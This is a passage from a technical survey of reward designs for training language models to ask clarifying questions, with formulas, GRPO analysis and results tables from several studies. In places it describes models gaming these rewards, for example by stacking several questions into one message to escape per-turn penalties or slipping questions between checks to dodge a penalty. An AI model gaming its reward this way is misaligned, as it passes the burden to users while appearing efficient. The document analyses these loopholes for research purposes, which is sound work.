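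The finding about stacked questions calls for some caution, because the model that searched for flaws was given "stacking multiple questions" as a typical example and may have reported it more readily than other flaws. Its instructions did not mention hedging, so the appearance of hedging on both lists is stronger evidence.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the better reply had none of the listed flaws. When they retrained the counselling model, its MindEval score again rose and then fell, and the new list of flaws still included stacked multi-part questions.

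## How is the cost of a question written into the reward?

Penalties for repeated or stacked questions don't apply to a well-made question. To make a model consider the user's time as well, developers penalize asking itself. They do this in several ways, and a model can avoid the penalty under most of them.

### Charging by the turn

The simplest price is a fixed charge. If $S$ is the score for the final answer, $n$ the number of turns spent on questions and $c$ the charge, the reward is

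$$R = S - cn$$

Zhang and colleagues, who examined incomplete queries to a commercial assistant, use this form in DialogGRPO, their training method.

A discount instead multiplies the score by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each turn:

$$R = S\gamma^n$$

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe this form in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* for models that decide when to stop asking questions. They argue that a model could otherwise keep asking forever.

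Suppose a model asks three questions, one per turn, and then gives a correct answer worth a reward of 1. A penalty of 0.1 per question reduces the reward to 1 − 0.3 = 0.70, while a discount factor of 0.9 per turn reduces it to 0.9³ = 0.729.

The totals are close, but the two forms differ in when another question is worth asking. If a wrong answer scores 0, the fixed charge makes a question worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Under the discount, the chance has to rise by a ninth of its current value, for example from 0.50 to about 0.56, or from 0.20 to about 0.22. The discount therefore requires a smaller improvement when the model is likely to be wrong, which is when it has most to gain from hedging.

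A discount also has no effect on a conversation that ends in a wrong answer worth 0, since 0 stays 0 however many questions the model asks. If wrong answers score −1, the discount rewards delay. At a discount of 0.9 per question, three pointless questions turn −1 into −0.729. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid rewarding delay in this way by assuming that the reward is never negative. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards efficient and helpful questions only if the final answer is right, so it also gives a failed conversation the same score after one question as after ten.

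The penalty can also rise with each question. *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) multiplies $c$ by the number of questions the model has already asked, so the first question has no penalty, the second has a penalty of $c$ and the third has a penalty of $2c$. The table compares the three forms, with $c$ at 0.1, right answers worth 1 and wrong answers worth 0.

| Conversation | Fixed charge | Discount | Rising charge |
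|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right answer at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three questions in three turns, then a right answer | 0.70 | 0.729 | 0.70 |
| Three questions in one message, then a right answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Three questions in three turns, then a wrong answer | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |

The third row shows a loophole. If the penalty depends on the number of turns, the model can put all three questions into one message and be penalized for only one, although the user still has to read and answer all three. Under the rising penalty, the model isn't penalized at all.

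One-question rules like the one Wei and colleagues use close this loophole directly. Ta and colleagues penalize the amount of text the assistant writes, so three questions incur about the same penalty however the model divides them up. But the penalty doesn't count the user's text, so a short question such as "What happened?" incurs little penalty even if the user has to type three paragraphs in reply.

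### When a charge cancels out

A charge can appear in the reward and still have no effect on training, because GRPO judges each attempt against its group's average. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the credit

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g$$

If every attempt pays the same charge, the average falls by the same amount, and no attempt's credit changes.

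In the earlier example, all five attempts at the clear version of the operating-loss question end in the right answer. If three of them first ask a needless question and lose 0.1 for it, they score 0.9 and the other two score 1. The average is 0.94, so the attempts that asked get −0.04 and the others get +0.06, and training discourages the question. But if all five ask it, they all score 0.9 and each gets a credit of 0. The penalty therefore does nothing to correct a model that asks every time, even though that model most needs correcting.

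Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which does not help when every attempt asks a question. When only some attempts ask, the size of the penalty for asking cancels out, as it can with IntentRL's penalties for repetition. In this example, the attempts that ask get a credit of −0.82 and the others get +1.22, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) train teams of models to choose the best option from a table of ratings. Each model sees only part of the table, so it has to share what it knows and ask its teammates for the rest. At every turn, the speaking model writes 16 candidate messages, and each loses the same 0.05 for taking the turn. Chen and colleagues note that this deduction "cancels from all action advantages" and so does not discourage speaking.

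The other deductions can still work. A candidate loses 0.10 if it requests a rating that the model already has or that no teammate holds, and another 0.10 if it doesn't answer a teammate's request when it could. Only some candidates make these mistakes, so the deductions separate them from the rest. A candidate also loses 0.01 for each rating that a message states. Chen and colleagues do not subtract the group's average from this part of the reward, so this deduction is cancelled only if all the candidates score the same.

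The penalties that Baldo and colleagues add during training can have the same problem. If all 16 replies to a prompt contain a stacked question, each loses 0.5 and none gains an advantage. The model can learn from the penalty only if at least one reply in the group avoids the flaw.

### Comparing a question with an immediate answer

One way to prevent the cancellation is to include both an answer and a question in each group. Song and colleagues do this in RO-PnR, which trains models to correct health misinformation. A simulated user repeats a false claim, and the model can either ask about the person's concern or give a correction. The training data include both options for each decision point. The answer's score is the quality of the correction the model can give now. The question's score is the best quality the model can reach by asking, minus a penalty that does not apply to the first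 question. Because the penalty lowers only the question's score, subtracting the group average does not cancel it.

Song and colleagues tested this on three small models. Each simulated user had one of three levels of health literacy and one of three levels of commitment to the false belief. A language model scored each correction from 0 to 1 for how well it suited its user. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the main dataset.

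| Method | Quality | Turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed number of questions | 0.71 | 5.00 |
| Ask only when confidence is low | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| RO-PnR, $c$ = 0.01 | 0.72 | 3.56 |
| RO-PnR, $c$ = 0 | 0.51 | 5.83 |
| RO-PnR, counting only the next reply | 0.60 | 2.00 |

Without the penalty for asking, the model asked more questions and made much worse corrections, below even the standard of a model that answered without asking (0.57). It was probably handling the longer conversations badly. In the last row, the reward counted only the gain from the user's next reply. The model then stopped asking too soon, because some questions don't help until several turns later.

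Song and colleagues report that RO-PnR has the highest quality after subtracting the cost of questions in nearly every comparison. But they set that cost so low that it changes the scores by only about 0.01, so the ranking depends almost entirely on quality. RO-PnR took 2.3 more turns than the confidence-based method to gain 0.03, which is worthwhile only if each turn costs the user less than about 0.013. Extra turns helped more on a second dataset, MisinfoCorrect, where RO-PnR reached 0.72 and the confidence-based method reached 0.60, a gain of about 0.05 per extra turn.

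The quality score also leaves out accuracy, so a model that learns when to ask from such a reward isn't penalized for factual errors. On a third dataset, 14% of the trained Gemma model's corrections contained a factual error, compared with 1% when Gemma asked a fixed number of questions. But Llama's error rate on the same data was lower with RO-PnR, at 8% against 13%.

Human raters preferred RO-PnR to asking a fixed number of questions in 79.7% of comparisons, mainly because its corrections seemed more explanatory, credible and practical. That preference doesn't show whether people minded the questions less.

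### An extra charge for questions that yield nothing

DialogGRPO compares questions only with other questions, so a penalty for using the current turn would apply equally to all of them and cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize only the questions that gain nothing.

Before training, the method maps out how each conversation could go. At every point, a strong language model proposes several questions, a simulated user replies, and the map records which hidden details each question recovers. A question that recovers at least one detail counts as productive, and its score is the average value of the conversations that could follow, plus a bonus for each detail recovered, up to a cap. The fixed penalty per turn lowers the value of longer continuations, so a question also scores higher if it shortens the rest of the conversation.

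A question that recovers nothing makes null progress, and its score is

$$R_{\text{null}} = \bar{Q} - \lambda$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average value of the continuations at that point and $\lambda$ is the charge for a turn. Vague, irrelevant and repeated questions all fall under this rule.

A model can avoid the penalty $\lambda$ by recovering a single detail, however minor. The rule can also rank a wasted question above a productive one, because a wasted question scores the average minus $\lambda$. If the average is 0.60 and $\lambda$ is 0.05, a wasted question scores 0.55. A question that recovers one detail scores only 0.50 if its continuations are worth 0.45 and the bonus is 0.05.

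The bonus for recovered details also rewards the model for asking about several details in one question. Zhang and colleagues write that without the bonus, the model loses its incentive to "pack multiple information units into a single question". Their simulated user makes this easy by answering every part in one reply. The cap limits the gain from doing so, and the trained model does not seem to have done it much. In tests, it recovered an average of 0.76 to 0.87 details per turn.

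For those tests, Zhang and colleagues took 250 complete queries and made two vague versions of each, one that blurred the user's goal and one that also removed details. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked a question first.

| Version of the model | Goal blurred | Goal and details removed | Complete query |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
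| Imitating the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The trained model asked about most vague queries and few complete ones, which is strong evidence that a model can learn when to ask and when to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to comparing questions within a group. They argue that training discourages asking when every possible question would gain little, but their formulas do not have that effect. When all the questions in a group are equally poor, each gets a credit of 0, and the training objective still makes a question with zero credit more likely. The model that only imitated good conversations was almost as restrained, so the restraint probably came mostly from examples of when to answer.

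Luo and colleagues also penalize off-topic questions in IntentRL. In their formula, the penalty depends on how many off-topic questions the model has already asked, so the first one isn't penalized. For repeated questions, they add 1 to the count to prevent this.

### Prices that depend on the type of question

The penalties in PPP, which Sun and colleagues grade by the user's effort, are one example of charging more for some questions than for others. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, base their prices on how much help a question brings. An agent searches a simulated building for a particular object, such as one of several laptops, and can question a helper who knows where it is. Each question adds a weight $w$ to the total cost, and the agent's score is

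$$R = S\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

where $S$ is 1 if it finds the object and 0 if not. The weight is 0.240 for a question about the route, 0.182 for the object's appearance, 0.162 for the room and 0.103 for confirming that an object is the right one. This is a discount with a different rate for each type. Three questions about the route reduce a success to 0.49, while three requests for confirmation reduce it to 0.73.

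The researchers derived the penalty weights from navigation instructions and dialogues written by people. A small language model rated how much each type of clue in them reduced uncertainty, and the more informative types received higher weights. These weights suit a test of how well an agent finds its own way, but they would be a poor measure of user burden, because directions are not necessarily harder to give than a description. They also discourage the agent from asking the questions that help it most.

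The model could try to cheat by asking for directions under the label of a question type with a smaller penalty. The helper prevents this by giving only information that fits the chosen type. For example, its answer to a question about appearance never reveals the room.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues used these penalties for scoring, not for training. They also showed them to the agent in its prompt, along with the number of questions it had left. On 500 searches, they compared this set-up with one that allowed unlimited questions without penalty, using the same language model in each agent.

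| Agent | Questions, free | Questions, priced | Success, free | Success, priced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GTA | 8.25 | 3.44 | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| MapGPT | 8.87 | 3.28 | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| NavGPT | 9.02 | 3.21 | 14.8% | 14.3% |
| COIN | 9.06 | 2.61 | 18.6% | 13.0% |

Three of the agents asked less than half as many questions and succeeded about as often, so most of the questions they had asked without a penalty were unnecessary. COIN's success rate fell more, perhaps because it stopped asking about the route altogether.

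The differences in penalty probably did not cause the improvement. GTA cut its questions about appearance by 86% but its questions about the route, the most heavily penalized type, by only 58%. The limit on questions or the instruction to be economical may have mattered more. The experiment also cannot show how these penalties would work in training, where a model could learn to exploit them over thousands of attempts.

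### Rewarding relevant questions that the user can answer

A reward can also favour good questions without charging for any. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, used this approach to train CLARITI, a small model that questions the user about a software fault before a separate agent tries to fix it. CLARITI asks everything in one message, so a charge per turn would treat three questions and ten alike. Its reward is the average of four scores:

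$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{diverse}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right)$$

The first score is the share of questions that the fault report does not already answer. It comes first because a model could otherwise get credit for asking about something in the report, such as an error code, which the user can certainly answer. The second score falls if the questions resemble each other or those the model asks about other faults, which discourages all-purpose templates. The third is the share of questions that the user could answer, meaning the full version of the report contains the information. This discourages questions about the program's inner workings. A set of questions that does too badly on any one score gets no reward.

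The fourth score weights each question by how much the type of information it asks for helps the agent. To find the weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed different details from fault reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the shortened reports. Error messages had the strongest association with success and received a weight of 0.340, compared with 0.184 for details of how to make the change and 0.105 for the expected behaviour. The order is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

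They tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, full report given | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 to within three reports in faults fixed, while asking 41% fewer questions. It seems to have needed fewer questions because it chose better topics, since 26.4% of its questions were about errors, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. The user could answer about 37% of CLARITI's questions, almost the same share as for GPT-5, so a typical set of three produced about one useful reply.

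After the first stage of training, which used example questions, CLARITI asked 1.5 questions per report and the agent fixed 24.2% of faults. Training with the reward then doubled the number of questions, and the extra ones were evidently useful.

Because all four scores are shares or averages, the reward does not depend directly on the number of questions. Ten good questions can score as well as one, though it is harder to keep ten new, varied and answerable. Averaging can also discourage a useful question, because the average weight falls when a new question has a lower weight than the earlier ones. If the model has already asked about the error, a second question about how to make the change lowers the average weight from 0.340 to 0.262, even if the agent needs both answers. A fixed penalty per question would discourage the second question only if its benefit were smaller than the penalty.

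Vijayvargiya and colleagues also trained versions without some of the scores. Without the relevance score, the agent fixed 32.0% of faults. Without the answerability score, it fixed only 24.4%, barely more than with no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions in that version had fallen only from 37% to 34%, and the agent fixed 29.6% of faults with questions from GPT-5 Nano, which had the same 34% share. That version's questions must have been less useful for some other reason, or the difference was partly due to chance.

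## How strong should the cost be?

If a question costs the model too little in training, the model learns to ask needless ones. If it costs too much, the model learns to guess when it should ask. The simplest way to look for a value in between is to train with several sizes of the fixed charge, written here as a weight $w$ on the number of requests to the user, $U$:

$$R = S - wU$$

$S$ is again the task score. As $w$ increases, the agent drops the least useful requests first and then more useful ones, so the user's burden and the agent's success both fall.

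Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried three weights in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* and found this pattern. They conclude that tuning the weight fails, because it did not improve both success and user burden. But the weight only sets how much success the agent should give up to spare the user a request, so no weight could improve both for an agent whose skills stay the same.

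A large weight can also stop the agent from becoming more skilled. Suppose a question raises the score by only 0.05 at the start of training, but would raise it by 0.30 once the agent has learned to use the reply. With $w$ at 0.10, each early question has a net loss of 0.05, so training discourages asking before the agent learns to use the replies. The agent ends up guessing, although each question would eventually have had a net gain of 0.20. Yao and colleagues similarly explain that the penalty limits exploration and that the task reward comes too rarely to guide learning on its own.

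The training curves from Sun and colleagues fit this account. When trained with their full reward, the agent first asked more questions that the user could not answer, then fewer. A much heavier penalty might have ended the early increase before the agent learned which questions were useful.

### Training better habits instead of raising the weight

In their own method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), Yao and colleagues set $w$ to zero. They first train the agent to imitate conversations that GPT-4o wrote to demonstrate good planning, in which the agent keeps track of its hypotheses, revises them when the evidence contradicts them, and gathers information early so that it can answer later. They then use reinforcement learning with the task reward and two small penalties. One applies when the agent turns to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between, and the other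 discourages it from using up its text allowance on long reasoning.

In these tests, turning to the user means submitting an answer for the user to check. In one game, the agent tries out numbers to discover a hidden formula, then submits a prediction. In the other two, it asks short questions, mostly answered by yes or no, to identify a hidden thing in one and explain a strange story in the other. Yao and colleagues count those questions as exploring the environment and do not penalize them. Their measure of burden therefore covers how much the agent relies on the user to check its guesses but leaves out clarifying questions.

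The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters. "Checks" is the percentage of the agent's moves in which it submits an answer to the user, and all scores are out of 100. UserRL is an earlier training method without BAO's planning examples or penalties.

| Training | Formula: score | Checks | Hidden thing: score | Checks | Story: score | Checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UserRL | 52.6 | 37.6 | 65.9 | 42.5 | 5.9 | 76.2 |
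| BAO | 69.2 | 21.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| BAO without planning examples | 47.4 | 24.8 | 56.1 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 33.6 |
| BAO without penalties | 71.8 | 37.6 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 8.1 | 87.0 |

BAO matched or beat UserRL in every game and relied on checks much less. The planning examples raised success in two of the three games, and the penalties accounted for most of the fall in checks. In the formula game, the version without penalties outscored full BAO, but only by about two problems.

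The percentage of checks can fall while the user's work increases. An agent that submits three answers in ten moves has a check rate of 30%. If it asks five more yes-or-no questions, the rate falls to 20%, but a real user would have five more questions to answer. The agent can also avoid the penalty for consecutive checks by putting a question between them. BAO may therefore have increased clarifying questions while reducing checks.

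Yao and colleagues also varied the penalty for consecutive checks in the formula game. With a penalty of 0.0005, the agent solved 73.1% of the problems and 24.2% of its moves were checks. With a penalty of 0.005, it solved 66.7% and checks fell to 20.6%. This looks like the same trade-off they found with $w$, though a difference of five problems could be due to chance.

These penalties are tiny next to the reward of 1 for a right answer, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify the penalties when every attempt at a problem fails. When some attempts succeed, the same penalties have little effect. The size of a penalty can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly it affects training.

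### Setting a budget and letting the price adjust

A developer may find it easier to say how many questions users will put up with than to put a value on each one. Constrained training starts from such a limit. If $n$ is the number of questions in a conversation and $d$ is the budget, the aim is to maximize the average score while keeping the average of $n$ at or below $d$. The standard technique turns the limit into a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

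$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}[S] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[n] - d)$$

After each batch of practice conversations, the training program compares the average number of questions $\bar{n}$ with the budget and moves the price by a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar{n} - d)\big)$$

If the model averages 0.856 questions against a budget of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the penalty per question rises by 0.1 × 0.356 = 0.0356. If the average later falls to 0.4, the penalty drops by 0.01. The penalty stops changing when the average matches the budget, or stays at zero if the model never uses the whole budget.

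A penalty that adjusts to keep the average number of questions near a target can work better than a fixed one when many questions are worth about the same. Suppose a question would raise the expected score by 0.08 on every request. With a fixed penalty of 0.07 per question, the best policy always asks, and with 0.09 it never does. A developer who wants the model to ask a question on about half of requests can't achieve that by changing the fixed penalty. An adjustable penalty would move up and down around 0.08 and pull the average back towards the target. Real questions differ in value, so the shift is less abrupt, but a small change in the penalty can still greatly change how often the model asks.

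The budget limits only the average number of questions, so a model can meet a budget of 0.5 per conversation by asking ten questions in one conversation and none in the next nineteen. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for agents that work under several different budgets. If training enforces only the overall average, an agent can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it by staying well under the loose ones. The paper's solution is to learn a separate penalty for each budget. A developer whose product handles both medical questions and film trivia might need separate penalties for the same reason.

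Lamb and colleagues also tested how harshly to penalize agents for exceeding a limit. Their agents had limits on steps, generated text or software calls, but not on questions to users. For each limit, the researchers measured how often an agent succeeded within it, and then how far each reward fell short of the best one.

| Treatment of an attempt that exceeds the budget | Average shortfall (percentage points) |
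|---|---:|
| Stop it at the limit | 7.6 |
| Learned price based on how often the agent overspends | 7.5 |
| Score it −1 | 6.0 |
| Score it 0 | 3.3 |
| Learned price, plus a penalty for the size of the overspend | 2.9 |

Scoring these attempts −1 generally kept the agents within budget most often, but somewhat lowered their success rate. Under that rule, a failure within budget scores higher than a success just over it, so the agent may give up too early. Stopping attempts at the limit did worse than letting them finish and scoring them 0, perhaps because a stopped agent can't learn from what happens past the limit. If the same holds for questions, developers should let practice conversations run over budget and score them lower instead of cutting them off.

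### Seven budgets for a coding model

*Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) applied an adjustable penalty to clarifying questions. The tasks were short programming problems whose descriptions were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Before submitting a program, the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, could question a simulated user who had the full description. The model's score was the share of hidden tests its program passed.

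They trained ten copies of the model with seven budgets from 0 to 2 questions per task. The budgets of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 each had two copies, which differed only in their random seeds. The table gives the results on 417 new tasks, where the model could ask questions without penalty.

| Budget | Questions per task | Tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 0.856 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
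| 0.75 | 0.782 and 0.719 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.859 and 1.072 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, both copies asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. With a budget of 0.5, they asked about half as many questions as the untrained model and did about as well. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 gave worse results than no training, and budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain.

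The copies with the tightest budgets also exceeded them. The copy with a budget of 0 never stopped asking questions. The copy with a budget of 0.25 met it exactly on the 52 tasks used to choose the final version, but averaged 0.417 questions on the test tasks. This may be because training did not act directly on the decision to ask. Each message begins with a marker that shows whether it asks or answers, and the update skips this marker. The penalty therefore discourages the wording of a question, and affects the decision to ask only through the parameters that both share.

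Rajput and Vogelstein argue that a fixed penalty would need separate tuning for every budget. Their method avoids the search for the right weight, but it still needs a new training run for each budget, which took about 11 hours on two graphics processors. The weight is also hard to interpret as a burden on the user. The method rescales the scores and the question counts to have the same spread before combining them, so a weight of 0.0356 does not mean that a question is as bad for the user as losing 3.56% of a finished task.

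### Why the budget counts questions

Each question counts against the budget, so the model cannot avoid the limit by asking several in one message. The simulated user reports how many separate pieces of information the model requests in each message.

In one task, the description no longer gave the sort order for a list or the rule for duplicates. The untrained model asked only about the order and passed 85% of the tests. A model trained with a budget of 1.0 asked about both in one message and passed all of them. This counted as two questions against the budget. If the budget had counted turns instead, the second question would not have added to the count.

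Counting questions does not measure how much work they take to answer. Under the simulated user's instructions, a request to describe the full behaviour of something counts as one question, so a model can use fewer questions by asking broadly. One trained model reasonably asked what the task was when the description was missing altogether, but asking so broadly would be a bad habit with a real user who had left out a single detail.

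### Were the gains due to better questions?

Training also improved the model's coding. One of the copies with a budget of 1.0 asked almost exactly as many questions as the untrained model, but its test pass rate was 8.8 percentage points higher. After training with this budget, the pass rate rose from 73.7% to 81.1% on tasks where the models asked nothing, and from 67.8% to 77.4% on tasks where they asked one question. The models did not ask about the same tasks, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gain evidently did not depend on asking more.

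In one example, the task was to write a function for the area of a triangle, and the description used "high" to mean "height". The untrained model asked whether "high" meant the height and was told yes, but it then submitted only the formula instead of a complete function, which passed no tests. A model trained with a budget of 0.5 submitted a correct function without asking. It had learned to skip a needless question, but it scored higher because it wrote a complete function.

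The untrained model is therefore a poor baseline for judging the budget. A fairer comparison is with copies that had the same training and a looser budget. The copies at 0.75 asked fewer questions and passed slightly fewer tests than those at 1.0, an ordinary trade-off. Rajput and Vogelstein acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of better questions from that of better code, and suggest training the questions while keeping the code-writing fixed. A check that takes less compute would be to test each trained copy again with questions turned off.

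The lack of further gains above a budget of 1.0 also leaves open whether more questions would have helped. With budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, the penalty for asking stayed at zero throughout training, so the budgets had no effect. These copies of the model had no incentive to use up their larger budgets, and they didn't learn to. Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that beyond some point the burden of more questions outweighs the benefit, but their study did not measure the burden on users.

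### Does a loose budget lead to endless questions?

With no penalty for asking questions, the coding model still never averaged more than 1.5 questions in any batch. This suggests that unpenalized questions don't always multiply, but several features of the training also limited them. The model asked less than one question per task at the start of training, and a separate penalty discouraged it from drifting far from its original behaviour. A conversation that reached six turns without an answer scored 0. Training also lasted only 80 rounds of 32 conversations.

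Other studies found the opposite, including a test by Song and colleagues in which asking carried no penalty. Song and colleagues score a question by the best result that could follow it, which makes asking look better in training than it usually turns out to be. Rajput and Vogelstein instead score the result that actually followed. In PPP, as training went on without the penalties for effort, the agent asked more and more questions that users could not easily answer. A short training run could miss this increase.

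Every description in the coding study was defective, so the study cannot show whether a budget teaches a model not to ask about clear requests. The copies with budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 did show some selectivity. They asked more about tasks with two or three defects than about tasks with one, and they tended to skip questions when a description was cut short but still easy to follow. But a model can learn to rank defective requests by difficulty without learning that some requests need no question.

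A budget chosen on such tasks may also allow a different number of questions per unclear request in a product. Suppose half of the product's requests are clear and the model asks nothing about them. An average budget of 0.75 questions per request then allows 1.5 for each unclear request, twice as many as in training. A fixed penalty per question avoids this problem because the gain needed to justify a question stays the same whatever the mix of requests.

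### What to sweep and plot

A developer should train with several cost strengths, including zero, and space the nonzero ones by multiples instead of equal steps. Song and colleagues found that raising the cost from zero to 0.01 made a large difference, while raising it further to 0.03 or 0.05 only reduced the average from 3.56 turns to 3.00, with almost the same quality. They did not test a cost high enough to make the model guess, so their results don't show how high the cost can safely go.

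Testing only two or three penalties may miss the best one, because a stronger penalty does not always trade one kind of error for another. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and varied the penalty for declining answerable ones. With no penalty, the model declined far too often. A penalty of 1 led to more right answers to answerable questions and fewer mistaken refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

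Each strength also needs to be tested with several random seeds. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, five GRPO runs used the same cost of 0.1 per question and differed only in their seeds. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training dialogues. By the end of training, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed at least two.

With two candidates left, a guess scores 1 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0, while a question that identifies the right one leads to a score of 0.9. By guessing, the model gave up an average gain nine times the cost of asking, so the cost does not explain why it guessed. A developer who saw only this run might have lowered the cost, thinking it too high, when the problem was in the training.

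The model stopped asking questions too early, but the usual summary figures would hardly have revealed it. Only 9% of the test dialogues needed two or more questions, so the run's average reward was still 0.881, compared with about 0.937 for the other four runs. Its ask rates looked perfect because the model still asked a first question in every ambiguous dialogue and none in the clear ones. Only a breakdown by the number of questions each dialogue needed showed the problem.

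The main plot should show task success against the number of questions per conversation, with a point for every run and separate curves for clear and underspecified requests. A single curve could hide needless questions about clear requests among useful questions about underspecified ones. Useful baselines for this plot are the untrained model, a trained model with questions turned off, and a policy that always asks one question. Plotting the question rate during training would show whether it has settled.

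A developer can choose a budget by comparing the extra tasks finished with the extra questions asked. In the coding study, raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.75 added about 0.30 questions per task and raised the completion rate, averaged over the two runs, by 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.18 of a finished task per extra question. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.0 added 0.21 questions and 1.7 points, or about 0.08 of a finished task per extra question. If the burden of answering a question offsets a tenth of the value of a finished task, the first increase is worthwhile and the second is not, so the developer should choose 0.75.

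The second slope could easily be zero or as steep as the first, because two runs with the same budget differed by 1.3 to 3.6 points. More runs near the chosen budget would therefore be more useful than testing budgets far from it. Berant and colleagues include the costs in the model's prompt and report the reward separately for each setting, so a gain at one cost can't hide a loss at another.

The chosen strength needs a final check on the product's own tasks, because an agent can ask more questions on a new task than the developer intended, even with the reward unchanged. Sun and colleagues trained their agent to find the parts of a program that needed changing, and it learned to ask about 1.2 questions per session. On the full job of fixing the program, it asked about 1.8, up from 0.1 before training.

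## Can a model learn from clear requests when not to ask?

A model trained only on unclear requests gets no examples of requests it should answer without asking. Several research groups therefore mix clear and ambiguous requests in training, label each one, and score the model's decision to ask or answer against the label. Unlike a fixed penalty for every question, this score can discourage needless questions without discouraging useful ones.

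A model can learn this almost perfectly when clear and ambiguous requests are easy to tell apart. In the shopping dialogues of *When to Ask, When to Answer*, an untrained model asked a question on 51.9% of the turns that needed none. After supervised training on labelled decisions, it asked on every ambiguous turn and on no clear one. But the prompt listed the objects that the user might mean, and on a clear turn the list had only one entry. The model could decide by counting the entries, which it cannot do with most requests.

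### How CIGAsk scores the decision

Li and colleagues used their method, CIGAsk, to produce the model that illustrated base rates earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, the dataset of financial questions that includes the operating-loss example, where 16% of requests are ambiguous. They first trained it on about 1,300 example conversations, after which it gave better answers but never asked anything. They then ran up to 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o as the simulated user and at most three questions per conversation.

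At the end of each conversation, the model gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its answer matches the right one, plus a bonus that depends on the label:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues chose 0 for the last case so that the model would not earn points merely for staying quiet. This choice makes asking more attractive. Suppose the model cannot tell whether a request is ambiguous and puts the chance at $a$. The bonus for asking is then $0.3a - 0.3(1-a)$ on average, and the bonus for answering is $-0.3a$. Asking scores higher when

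$$0.6a - 0.3 > -0.3a, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If answering a clear request also earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half. Replacing 0.3 with another value would not change either threshold.

GRPO probably moves the real threshold to somewhere between the two. It divides by the standard deviation, so when all the attempts answer equally well, the gap of 0.3 on a clear request counts as much as the gap of 0.6 on an ambiguous one.

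The penalty is also the same for one needless question as for three, so the bonus does nothing to prevent stalling.

A separate reward covers the quality of each question. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer $y$ twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The question earns

$$0.3\,\big[\log P(y \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(y \mid \text{without reply})\big]$$

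with limits of −0.15 and +0.6. A reply that doubles the probability of the right answer is worth about 0.21. The training program then standardises these rewards across all the questions that the model asked about the same request. Better questions gain credit and worse ones lose it, but the credits average zero, so this information reward does not directly favour asking over answering.

Freezing the copy matters, because when the model in training judged its own questions instead, it ended up asking about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests and 9.8% of clear ones.

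### What each reward taught the model

Li and colleagues trained versions without one or both of the added rewards and tested them on 1,952 requests.

| Rewards besides the answer score | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear | Answer score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bonus and information | 0.873 | 0.260 | 0.795 |
| Information only | 0.171 | 0.036 | 0.736 |
| Bonus only | 0.763 | 0.167 | 0.744 |
| Neither | 0.087 | 0.035 | 0.683 |

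When only the final answer was rewarded, the model asked almost no questions. It never asked before GRPO training began, so GRPO had few questions to learn from. This counts against the idea that models will over-ask whenever training rewards right answers. On PACIFIC, frequent needless questions appeared only when the reward included points for asking.

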